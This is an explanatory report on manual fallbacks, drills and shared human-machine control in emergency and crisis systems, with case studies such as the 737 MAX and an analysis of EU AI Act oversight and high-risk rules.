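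Keeping copper phone lines just for emergencies would be expensive, and the lines are vulnerable to theft. In Oregon in November 2026, the theft of about $100 worth of wire disrupted emergency calls for nine hours (Adame, 2026, *Man arrested on suspicion of wire theft that led to 911 outage*). For most places, radios with charged batteries are probably a better investment than an old phone network.

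Services also lose the knowledge of how to work manually, as operators' skills fade and those who once worked on paper retire. Cahill recommends assembling a team of staff who remember how the service did each job before the current technology. This works only while such people are still available, so a service that replaced its paper cards twenty years ago should probably consult them soon.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

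Some software engineers think fallbacks do more harm than good. Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon argues this about large computer services in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*.

1. A fallback rarely runs, so its faults stay hidden.
2. It runs when something else has already failed, often under a heavy load that nobody has tested.
3. It can therefore turn a small failure into a large one.
4. The effort is better spent on making the main system reliable.

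Gabrielson's example is an early outage of Amazon's own website. Its pages showed delivery times, which each web server took from a stored copy of the data. If the stored copy was unavailable, the server queried the main database directly. This worked when one copy failed. Then nearly all the copies failed at about the same time, and the servers overwhelmed the database with queries. The website went down and the warehouses stopped. Without the fallback, the pages would only have lacked delivery times.

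Paper and radio fallbacks can also fail. Forms go out of date, radio batteries lose their charge, and staff may never have used either fallback under pressure. A fallback can also overload another service, as when Oakland sent people from its non-emergency line to 911.

The third premise depends on what the fallback shares with the rest of the system. Amazon's fallback failed so badly because it used the same database as everything else. Index cards can't bring down a database, although they can be slow and full of errors.

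A dispatch centre needs some fallback, however unreliable, because no amount of engineering will keep its main system up all the time and it can't leave a call about a cardiac arrest unanswered. An online shop has less at stake when part of its system fails. If Amazon leaves a delivery time blank, the customer loses very little.

Gabrielson advises engineers who can't avoid a fallback to use it as often as possible in normal operation. For example, a service with two independent routes can send some traffic along both every day, so that a fault in either soon shows up.

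### Drills and hidden faults

Safety engineers have a simple formula for how much regular use helps. They call a check that looks for hidden faults in standby equipment a proof test. If hidden faults occur at an average rate λ and people test at intervals of T, the fallback is unavailable for about this fraction of the time:

U ≈ λT/2

The formula halves the test interval because a fault is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. Suppose a radio fallback develops one hidden fault every five years, so λ is 0.2 a year. With yearly tests, U is 0.2 × 1/2 = 10%. With monthly tests, U is 0.2 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.8%.

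The table applies both figures to the earlier example, in which the main system is down for 88 hours a year, and shows how many hours a year neither system works.

| | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 8.8 hours | 0.7 hours |
| One main failure in ten disables both | 16.6 hours | 9.4 hours |

Monthly tests remove more than nine-tenths of the lost time if the systems fail independently, but less than half if a single cause can disable both. Testing can't remove the 8.8 hours lost to these shared failures unless a test reveals what the systems have in common. For example, switching off power to the whole building would reveal whether both depend on it, but checking that a radio works wouldn't.

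The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that somebody repairs it immediately. Suppose a monthly test finds only four-fifths of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full overhaul every five years. The faults that the test can find keep the fallback down for about 0.7% of the time. The others occur at a rate of 0.04 a year and add 0.04 × 5/2, or 10%. The total is slightly worse than with a thorough test once a year, so a service that starts its generator every month without connecting any load may overestimate the generator's reliability.

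A drill tests people as a proof test tests equipment. Cahill says that a plan nobody has trained on doesn't exist. The proof-test formula fits people less well than radios, because people don't lose an ability at a single moment and practice improves their performance as well as revealing faults.

Drills also reduce service. Going from yearly to monthly drills adds 11 a year. If each puts the whole centre on paper for an hour, at 30% of its normal output, the centre loses the equivalent of 7.7 hours of full service. With the shared cause in the table, it also has about seven fewer hours a year with no service. But it would spend those seven hours on paper, which is worth only about two hours of full service, so on these numbers the extra drills lose more service than they save.

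A drill poses almost no risk to callers if the centre holds it at four in the morning, when calls may come in at a quarter of the average rate and staff can handle them all on paper. But it doesn't show how staff would cope with a busy evening. To test that, two or three people could process recorded calls on cards at full speed while their colleagues keep answering real ones. Neither drill is fully realistic, but together they would reveal most of the problems that a live daytime drill would, at far less risk to callers.

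### Fallbacks that exist only in the plan

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, an analysis of British financial firms that depend on AI, Shelby (2026) argues that human oversight protects a company against AI failure only if the manual process has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise it often enough. Companies often list human oversight as their protection against such failures. If a company has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and says the company should treat the AI as something it can't do without.

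One of Shelby's examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions while a staffed contact centre stands ready to take over. The arrangement is sound at first, but the company might later cut the contact centre to save money, and nobody might notice that the fallback has gone because the assistant is still working.

Emergency call centres face the same temptation to cut staff. In the earlier example, eight of a centre's ten call-takers are busy on average. When software starts to handle 40% of the calls, only 4.8 are busy on average, and the centre cuts its staff to six. If the software fails, the calls again need eight people, and six can answer at most three-quarters of them, even if they are as skilled as before.

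Shelby's argument is about banks and insurers, and it offers a framework rather than data on how many fallbacks are fictional. The reasoning also applies well to crisis systems, and it is at least consistent with the hospital reports in which staff had no outage procedure or didn't follow the one they had.

Some writers on AI safety want organisations to test whether they could run their core operations without AI for 72 hours, under stress, starting this week. To pass, an organisation would need stated triggers for switching the AI off, a named person with the authority to do it, and a procedure that staff have rehearsed. It would also measure how long people take to stabilise operations manually. One suggested target for a chemical plant is 30 minutes.

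The length of the test matters because a short exercise can rely on the best people. A 72-hour test covers nine eight-hour shifts, so night staff and the newest recruits have to cope too, and problems such as tired supervisors and a shortage of forms have time to appear. The test is longer than the blackouts in Ukraine or the loss of Oakland's dispatch software, but shorter than Vermont's outage.

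A full test of the manual fallback on a live emergency service would be hard to justify because callers would bear the risk. A service could start with one function for one shift and extend the test as staff improve. The AI would keep running in the background so that a supervisor could step in if its advice suggested that someone had missed an urgent call.

A centre could pass a three-day test without AI while still relying on its phones, screens and databases throughout. To prepare for an attack like the one in Ukraine, or for a cut cable, it also needs a separate drill with the network disconnected.

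## Shared control between people and machines

In shared control, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, whereas in a handover or manual fallback the person replaces the machine. For example, the operator of a search robot pushes a joystick forward while the robot's software steers slightly to one side to avoid a hole. Shared control is attractive for emergencies because a person is already involved when the machine gets into difficulty, so nobody has to take over suddenly.

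### Sharing, taking turns, supervising and advising

In traded control, the person and the machine take turns controlling the same task. Adaptive cruise control, for example, follows the car in front until it reaches its limits and the driver has to take over. In supervisory control, the person sets intermediate goals and the machine reaches them by itself, as when an operator clicks on a doorway on a map and a robot drives there.

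Researchers have often used "shared control" loosely, so *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) proposed a definition with three conditions. The person and the machine must perceive and act together, the task must be dynamic, and either must be able to do it alone "under ideal circumstances".

The first condition rules out traded control. It also rules out warnings and decision support, such as software that only recommends an ambulance crew, because these help a person to perceive but don't act. The third condition rules out stability systems that correct a vehicle faster than any person could, since a driver couldn't do that job if the computer failed. This condition is useful in an outage because it gives the person and the machine at least some chance of managing without each other.

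Under adjustable autonomy, the division of work changes with conditions. A robot might drive itself along a clear corridor, share the steering in rubble, and leave all the driving to its operator when dust blocks its laser scanner. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) distinguishes human-initiative systems, in which only the operator can change the level of autonomy, from mixed-initiative systems, in which the software can change it too.

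### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average of what the two partners want:

command = (1 − α) × human input + α × machine input

The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching between person and machine is a special case of blending in which one partner has all the weight.

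A designer might make α fall as the machine's data ages. Suppose a robot is approaching a hole marked on its software's map. The operator commands 1 metre a second and the software commands 0.4. α is 0.8 with fresh data and falls steadily to 0 when the data is ten seconds old. The robot moves at 0.52 metres a second with fresh data, 0.76 when the data is five seconds old, and 1 metre a second from ten seconds on.

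The robot therefore speeds up towards the hole as its map gets older. That is fine if the operator can see the hole, but not if the operator is watching video over a failing link. If the robot's own scanner still works and only the link is slow, the operator has the older information and α should rise. A sensible rule would compare the age of the robot's data with the age of the operator's.

Researchers have also tied α to other factors. The system in *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when the machine is uncertain, when the two commands diverge, or when the person pushes the controls hard. It changes α gradually so that the person has time to react. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes weights that depend on the machine's confidence in its estimate of what the person wants, or the robot's distance from an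 obstacle.

### When the average hits the obstacle

A blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, a robot may be heading straight for a pillar 6 metres away, which it will clear if its centre passes at least 0.8 metres from the pillar's centre. The operator steers 15 degrees left and the software steers 15 degrees right. Either command alone would take the robot past the pillar with about 1.6 metres between their centres, but blending them with equal weights sends the robot straight into it. The robot hits the pillar at any α between about 0.25 and 0.75, which is half of the possible settings.

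Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found this failure in simulations of a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. They generated 20,000 scenarios with a program that searches for many different kinds of failure, and gave the machine a weight of 0.6. Some collisions happened even when the simulated operator steered almost perfectly, because the operator and the machine had chosen opposite sides of the obstacle. Since the program was searching for failures, the number of collisions it found is weak evidence of how often they would happen in normal use.

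They also tested a method in which the software alone works out the movement, using the joystick as evidence of where the person wants to go. It produced hardly any collisions, and the arm took 6.7 seconds on average to finish, compared with 8 seconds for blending, where opposing commands often partly cancelled out. But this test had only one possible goal, so the software couldn't guess it wrongly. In another test, with two objects lined up in front of the robot, the arm sometimes failed to reach the right one. With this method, an operator whose robot has an out-of-date map would also have no direct way to force it onto a different path.

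Blending a person's commands with the software's is dangerous without a collision guard, which ignores unsafe commands from the person, but the guard can leave the machine stuck. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) shows this with a car that has to merge into heavy traffic. The software can't find a route that meets its safety threshold, so it holds the car in place and keeps overriding the driver. A rescue robot at a narrow gap in the rubble could get stuck in the same way.

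*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) attributes the underlying problem to the machine contributing only its single best decision, which the formula then averages with the person's. In the pillar example, the software presumably had a good route on the left as well. If it kept both routes as options, it could pick the one that matched the operator's choice.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the average but calculates α from the angle between the two commands. α is almost 1 when the partners agree on the direction, 0.5 when their commands are at right angles, and almost 0 when they are opposed. The commands at the pillar are only 30 degrees apart, so α would be 0.99 and the robot would pass safely on the machine's side. But if the robot were much closer and the partners steered 45 degrees to opposite sides, α would be 0.5 and the robot would hit the pillar.

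### Force, subtasks and goals

Blending also hides what the machine is doing, since the person feels only their own joystick. The main alternative is for the machine to act through the same controls as the person. It gently pushes the steering wheel or pedal towards its target position, and the person can go along with it or push back. Abbink and colleagues prefer this because the driver feels any disagreement immediately and can overrule the machine, whereas blending gives the machine final control of the steering.

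One cited study compared a pedal of this kind with adaptive cruise control in heavy traffic on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers preferred the pedal, mainly because the cruise control kept disengaging in slow traffic and they had to switch it back on each time. Some surgical robots use the same principle. The surgeon moves the arm freely and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned area.

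Force feedback is less suitable for a distant machine because, when the link is delayed, the operator feels the push from an obstacle late and the operator's response reaches the machine even later. A fast drone therefore needs to brake automatically.

A person and a machine can instead divide the task. Researchers have tried this in heart surgery, where a robot moves the instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon operates on what looks like a still heart. Both move the same tool, but they rarely conflict because each controls a different part of the movement. On a search robot, the operator might choose the direction while the software sets the speed. Dividing the task fails if the subtasks affect each other, for example if the operator turns the robot sharply just as the software speeds it up.

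The partners could also agree on a goal before either starts to move. A robot travelling at 1 metre a second, 6 metres from the pillar, has almost six seconds to show "passing right" on the screen and let the operator change it. Abbink and colleagues recommend this for brain-controlled wheelchairs, which should announce a turn early enough for the user to overrule it. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest something similar for ports, though they haven't tested it. Software would negotiate a docking schedule with the operators instead of assigning it.

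### Is sharing better than taking turns?

Supporters of shared control expect it to help most when conditions change quickly. The person stays aware of the situation and notices early when the machine is performing poorly, which avoids much of the out-of-the-loop problem that makes handovers hard. The person and the machine can also make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, software can hold a drone steady in the wind while its operator looks for survivors.

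Shared control may also protect against a bad takeover. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* describes a driver who has been texting, looks up, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Under traded control, grabbing the wheel gives the driver complete control at the worst moment. A blended system with a collision guard would keep driving safely.

The objections to shared control are also practical. If a person and a machine are both steering, it may be unclear which is responsible for avoiding the next obstacle, and each may leave it to the other. Working out what the machine is doing also takes effort, and *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* warns that systems that override people without explanation frustrate them and lose their trust.

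Shared control also requires the operator's continuous attention. In traded control, the operator can safely attend to something else if the machine reliably detects when it needs help and alerts them early enough. Abbink and colleagues accept that traded control is the better choice in such cases. For example, a Waymo agent responsible for 43 cars couldn't share the steering of one without neglecting the others.

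Dependence on a communications link is probably the most serious objection to shared steering in an outage. A person who sets a goal once a minute can work through short interruptions, but one who shares the steering needs a continuous connection in both directions. Sending twenty joystick commands a second, each containing seven 32-bit numbers, takes about 4,500 bits per second. The commands would fit through the 9,600-bit-per-second link in DARPA's 2015 robot finals, but live video wouldn't.

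Losing the link can also change how control is shared without anyone deciding to change it. In Zhou and colleagues' system, α becomes 1 whenever the person isn't touching the controls. If the link broke, the robot would carry on with full authority because it couldn't distinguish a broken link from an operator who was happy with what it was doing. A system like this needs a heartbeat signal from the operator's controls and a rule for what to do when the signal stops.

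### What happened in the experiments

Chiou and colleagues tested adjustable autonomy by having sixteen people drive a simulated robot through an arena of 11 by 13.5 metres and back, in a task inspired by disaster response. At some points the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its automatic driving worse. At others they distracted the operator by asking whether pairs of rotated objects were identical. Either the robot or the operator could therefore become the weaker driver.

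When only the operator could switch between manual and automatic driving, the trip took 418 seconds on average. When the software could switch too, it took 374 seconds, about 11% less. Operators also rated the workload lower, at 33 points out of 100 instead of 44. The number of collisions didn't differ significantly.

This is only tentative evidence for giving the software some initiative, because the same people had done the operator-only test in the same arena seven months earlier. They may simply have got better at it, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average trip. Several participants said they were reassured that it would step in, and this may be the main way it helped.

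In a third version, the software did all the switching. The trip took 392 seconds, and the operator's workload was the lowest of all the versions, at 29 points. Deciding who should be in control evidently adds to the operator's workload. When the team moved to a real robot, they also found what they call a conflict for control between the operator and the software that changes the level of autonomy.

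*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 real search missions, totaling ten hours, based on DARPA's underground challenge. Robots searched for objects either alone or with human operators. The teams with operators found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents. They also found the first object sooner, but were slower to respond to information from the robots. The results strongly support keeping people involved, but for about 70% of the time the operators used supervisory control, directing robots that otherwise drove themselves, rather than steering jointly with them.

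The best numbers directly comparing sharing control with taking turns come from Zhou and colleagues' study of a robot arm, which did not involve rescue. Fourteen people used a game controller to help with tasks such as putting cups on plates and, with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Equipment trouble kept one of them from doing the real-arm tasks.

| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success on real arm | Workload on real arm (0–100) |
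|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |
| Person overrides machine while touching the controls | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |

On the real arm, people succeeded about twice as often with help from a machine that nearly always failed on its own. This is good evidence that human and machine strengths can combine. In the simulation, however, the equal blend of human and machine control did not help, probably because one task required people to push steadily against the machine's actions.

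Traded control worked best on the real arm. In this version, people took over by moving a stick and gave control back by letting go. With only 13 people, its ten-point lead over the agreement-weighted blend may be chance. But the result makes it hard to argue that the person and the machine need to steer at the same time. It may matter more that the person can take over quickly and is already watching.

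*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) supports the same conclusion. People drove a simulated telepresence robot with a joystick, either by adjusting its path as it moved or by pressing a button to take over, and the two methods had similar outcomes.

Shared control may still have a safety advantage that these measures miss. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people steered a legged robot around obstacles. The machine had a weight of 0.3, which dropped to 0.1 when the person used the joystick. The closest the robot came to the centre of an obstacle was 25 centimetres with shared control and 16 without, but these figures cover only three people.

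We can learn little from these results about a failing link. The signal from the controller to Zhou and colleagues' real arm took about 15 milliseconds, and people used the control around 45% of the time. At that rate, if one person were helping two arms that needed help independently, both would need attention at once about a fifth of the time.

Abbink and colleagues admitted in 2018 that they had no solid evidence for their belief that shared control avoids the known problems of traded control. They and other researchers had mostly compared shared control with manual control, on tasks that suited the machine. They recommended also testing systems outside the conditions they were designed for. Chiou and colleagues did this to some extent by adding noise to the scanner, but a rescue robot will also face many unplanned problems.

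### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a tragic example of a person and a machine working against each other. Boeing gave the aircraft new engines that changed how it handled at steep angles, and added software called MCAS to compensate. When the wing seemed to meet the air too steeply in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

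On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight control system, pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with a switch on the control column. MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who corrected the stabiliser less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

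Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, the aircraft would be 2.5 degrees out of balance after five rounds. Pulling back on the column didn't stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it would have interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser.

MCAS could not treat the pilots' 20 corrections as a sign that it was wrong. The pilots could see and hear the wheels that turn with the stabiliser, and feel the column getting heavier, but Boeing's manuals hadn't mentioned MCAS. The same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so it disrupted the pilots as well as the software, much as the blocked probes did on Air France 447.

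A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta by hand. Switching it off saved the flight because it ended the struggle over control and gave the crew full manual control.

A manual fallback that works at one speed may be physically impossible at another. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

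Any automation that acts on the same controls as a person shares control in practice, whether or not its designers thought of it that way. MCAS shared control in this sense, though a supporter of shared control could fairly object that it was never designed as a partner. It breaks Abbink and colleagues' first design rule, that each side should directly perceive how the other is changing the outcome. The objection is right about good design, but it does little to help an operator whose automation was not designed that way.

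Boeing's revised software, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. In the blending formula, this last change limits the machine's share. The limit protects the crew even from faults that the sensor comparison misses, and would be sensible for a rescue robot too.

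### Shared decisions in control rooms

Most choices in a control room can't be blended. If a dispatcher wants to send the last ambulance north and the software recommends south, averaging the two is no use. They have to share the decision by working out a plan together. For instance, the dispatcher rules out a flooded road, and the software finds the best remaining crew.

People also need time to disagree with a machine. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which people rejected 48% of incorrect AI predictions when they had 10 seconds to decide, and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

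If 10 predictions in every 100 are wrong, the extra 15 seconds per prediction would prevent about two more errors and take 25 minutes of staff time. The researchers suggest giving people more time only when the AI's confidence is low. If the 20 least confident predictions included all the wrong ones, preventing the same two errors would take only five minutes. This method would fail if the AI were confidently wrong in an unfamiliar disaster, because people would then have the least time to notice the error.

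Sharma and Pursiainen propose adjusting how control is shared for each task, switching between the four oversight arrangements or using several at once. The choice would depend on factors such as how complex the task is, the consequences of an error, how fast someone has to respond, and how busy the staff already are. During a flood, software might run the pumps by itself while staff supervise the drones and approve each road closure, and the head of the crisis team sets the priorities.

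This is more realistic than choosing one level of autonomy for a whole control room. But four tasks with four possible arrangements each give 256 combinations, and staff who lose track of the current one may wait for the machine to act when it needs their input. As with degraded modes, a centre would have to settle on a few combinations and practise them. Someone also has to be in charge of switching, or the conflict for control that Chiou and colleagues saw with one robot could arise across a whole control room. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulation-based training and operational testing, but their paper is an argument and doesn't report a trial.

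SAPEA's December 2025 review found much research on human control of weapons, automated vehicles and healthcare, but concluded that nobody yet seems to have shown how much control people should keep over each use of AI in crisis management. It adds that the standard models for dividing work between people and machines assume one operator in a stable setting, whereas a crisis involves many people and many machines. Giving the machines more autonomy in such a setting can make the whole group perform worse, because people lose track of the situation and coordination breaks down.

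The experiments with search robots do little to weaken the conclusion, because they mostly show that some human involvement is better than none, or that switching can work in a small arena. A dispatch centre can't use them to decide whether its staff should approve every crew assignment, only the doubtful ones, or just watch. Zhou and colleagues' study, which came out six months after the review, doesn't settle this either, because it is about cups and pens.

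A dispatch centre could test this fairly cheaply with recorded calls. Staff would handle the same busy evening under each of the three arrangements, and the order would differ between teams so that practice didn't favour one arrangement. Halfway through, the organisers would freeze the crew positions without telling anyone. They would then measure how long staff took to notice, how many urgent calls waited too long, and whether everyone in the room could correctly say who was assigning the crews.

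## Authority and responsibility when control changes hands

After a handover, the authority to make a decision, the ability to make it well, and the blame if it goes wrong can lie with different parties. If a patient dies, people in a control room may disagree about who was responsible even if they all agree on who was assigning the ambulance crews.

Suppose dispatch software wrongly ranks a stroke patient as non-urgent at 14:00. At 14:06 it loses its feed of crew positions, and a dispatcher takes over. The dispatcher needs until 14:10 to read through the waiting calls, but the patient dies at 14:08. From 14:06 the dispatcher has the authority to send a crew, but can't use it well until 14:10. An inquiry that asks only who was in control at 14:08 will blame the dispatcher for the software's mistake.

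Authority and ability may not go together even when there is no handover. A technician at a pumping station may see that the river is about to flood a street but have no authority to order an evacuation. California officials can order robotaxis to leave an area, but the cars may be stuck there.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep control but disagreed about what that meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires outcomes to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what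 it can do and knows that others may fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

By this definition, someone who approves every step may still lack control. If software proposes 120 crew assignments an hour and a dispatcher needs 40 seconds to check each one, the dispatcher can check at most 90 and has to approve the other 30 unread. SAPEA adds that approval gives a person control only if they can understand and question the machine's advice. A flood pump that starts automatically, however, can meet both conditions if engineers who understand it chose a sensible water level to trigger it.

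An outage can break the tracking condition even if the software works correctly. If the pump's gauge jams, the pump still follows its rule but no longer responds to the river. Graceful degradation helps because it limits a system to actions its remaining information can support. Tracing tends to fail more slowly, as the engineers who understood the system leave and nobody replaces their knowledge.

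The definition doesn't settle whose reasons count when people disagree. A mayor may want a bridge open for evacuees while the fire service wants it closed, and no software can follow both. SAPEA describes a partial remedy called the moral operational design domain, a stated boundary around what a system can and ought to do. A drone might be able to estimate which of two casualties is more likely to survive, but its operators could leave the choice between them to a medic. Somebody still has to draw the boundary, but they can do it before the emergency, when there is time to consult the people it affects.

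### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming the nearest person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France 447.

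In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety operator, who was alone in the car, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

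The operator had neglected the job and was partly to blame, but the Safety Board also criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' attention drifting. Uber had previously put two people in each car.

The obvious reply to Elish is that somebody still has to be responsible. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operating decisions to machines blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. When blame is spread this widely, nobody has a strong reason to stop a system that looks wrong. In the Optus outage, two companies dismissed alerts. A named person with a duty to investigate those alerts might have handled them better, and the victims' families would have known whom to ask for an explanation.

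This seems right, provided the named person has the power, information and time to do what people expect of them. At 14:08 the dispatcher in the example had the power but not the information or the time. It would be fairer to name different people for different decisions, such as approving the software, setting staffing levels and accepting control. The software could also record what it showed the dispatcher and when, so that an inquiry could distinguish the software's errors from the dispatcher's.

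### Does European law forbid full automation?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets strict requirements for AI that it classifies as high-risk. Two sources disagree about what these requirements mean for automated crisis systems. SAPEA says the Act "explicitly prohibits" human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, even when time is short, while Sharma and Pursiainen say it "does not prohibit fully automated operation".

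The legal text mostly supports Sharma and Pursiainen. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. None of this requires a person to approve an action before the system takes it.

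Article 14 explicitly requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule applies "in addition" to the general ones, and would be largely unnecessary if they already required human approval. Under the article, oversight should also fit the system's level of autonomy, which makes sense only if the law allows different levels.

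SAPEA is right on a narrower point, because it describes a human-out-of-the-loop system as one that runs without routine human oversight, and Article 26 of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk AI to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dispatch centre therefore couldn't leave its software running with nobody responsible for overseeing it, but it could let the software send every crew automatically while a trained supervisor watched and could step in.

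Other laws may restrict even this arrangement. SAPEA notes that EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority.

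Article 14 has no specific rule for a lost link. A high-risk system probably shouldn't run for long when nobody can reach it, because people must be able to oversee it while it is in use. But the article allows safeguards that the manufacturer builds into the system, and a permission that expires after ten minutes without contact could well be one. The requirement for a stop button is harder to apply to dispatch software, because the button must halt the system "in a safe state", and stopping is safe only if somebody else starts sending the crews.

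### Backups are optional

For robustness, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, according to the 2024 text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness "may" come from technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

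Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience but leaves the method open. A second server running the same software would presumably count as redundancy, even though one bad input could stop both, as happened to British air traffic control in 2023. The article doesn't require paper forms, staff who can work without the software, or drills. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards could fill some of the gaps, but they are late.

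The flexibility helps because a backup that suits a power grid may be useless to a call centre. But "as resilient as possible" gives a buyer little to check. A centre that wants to know whether it can operate overnight without its software will have to require a test in its own contract.

### Which crisis systems count as high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. They also include using AI as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure* give draft examples, some of which appear below.

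| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls and routes responders | Yes | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Flags life-threatening calls for a call-taker, who decides | Yes | It still classifies calls |
| Transcribes unclear calls | No | It doesn't judge the call |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and triggers the dispatch of crews | Yes | It helps decide where crews go |
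| Forecasts floods or wildfires in general | No | It has no link to dispatch |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, using drones and sensors | Exempt | It presents facts without ranking patients |
| Adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |

The second row shows that a centre can't avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox draws the same conclusion from the draft guidelines, which treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification. Human review can still help a borderline system qualify for an exemption. The Commission would exempt software that helps a fire service position its crews before a probable wildfire, because the software only prepares an assessment that analysts and a commander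 then evaluate and confirm.

The last row is questionable. The Commission reasons that a false warning wouldn't itself cause an outage. But a warning system can also fail to warn, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003, and operators who rely on it may then miss a real fault. The grid examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check.

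The Commission also excludes from the emergency-call category AI that only carries emergency calls across a network, though it accepts that such AI may affect whether the service is available. The failures at Optus and Allerium happened at this stage, but they were caused by a botched upgrade and a bad cable rather than AI. More generally, the Act doesn't cover automation that only follows rules people have written, such as substation relays and probably software like the 737 MAX's MCAS.

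Some crises may also fall outside the Act because, as SAPEA notes, it exempts AI used for military or national security purposes. The same software could therefore be subject to the Act during a chemical spill but exempt after a chemical attack, even though people at the scene would need the same protection in both.

### When the rules apply

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

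| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, including dispatch and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many emergency call centres are public, so the AI they already use may have until then. The exemption covers a whole model rather than a single unit, so a company could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies afterwards.

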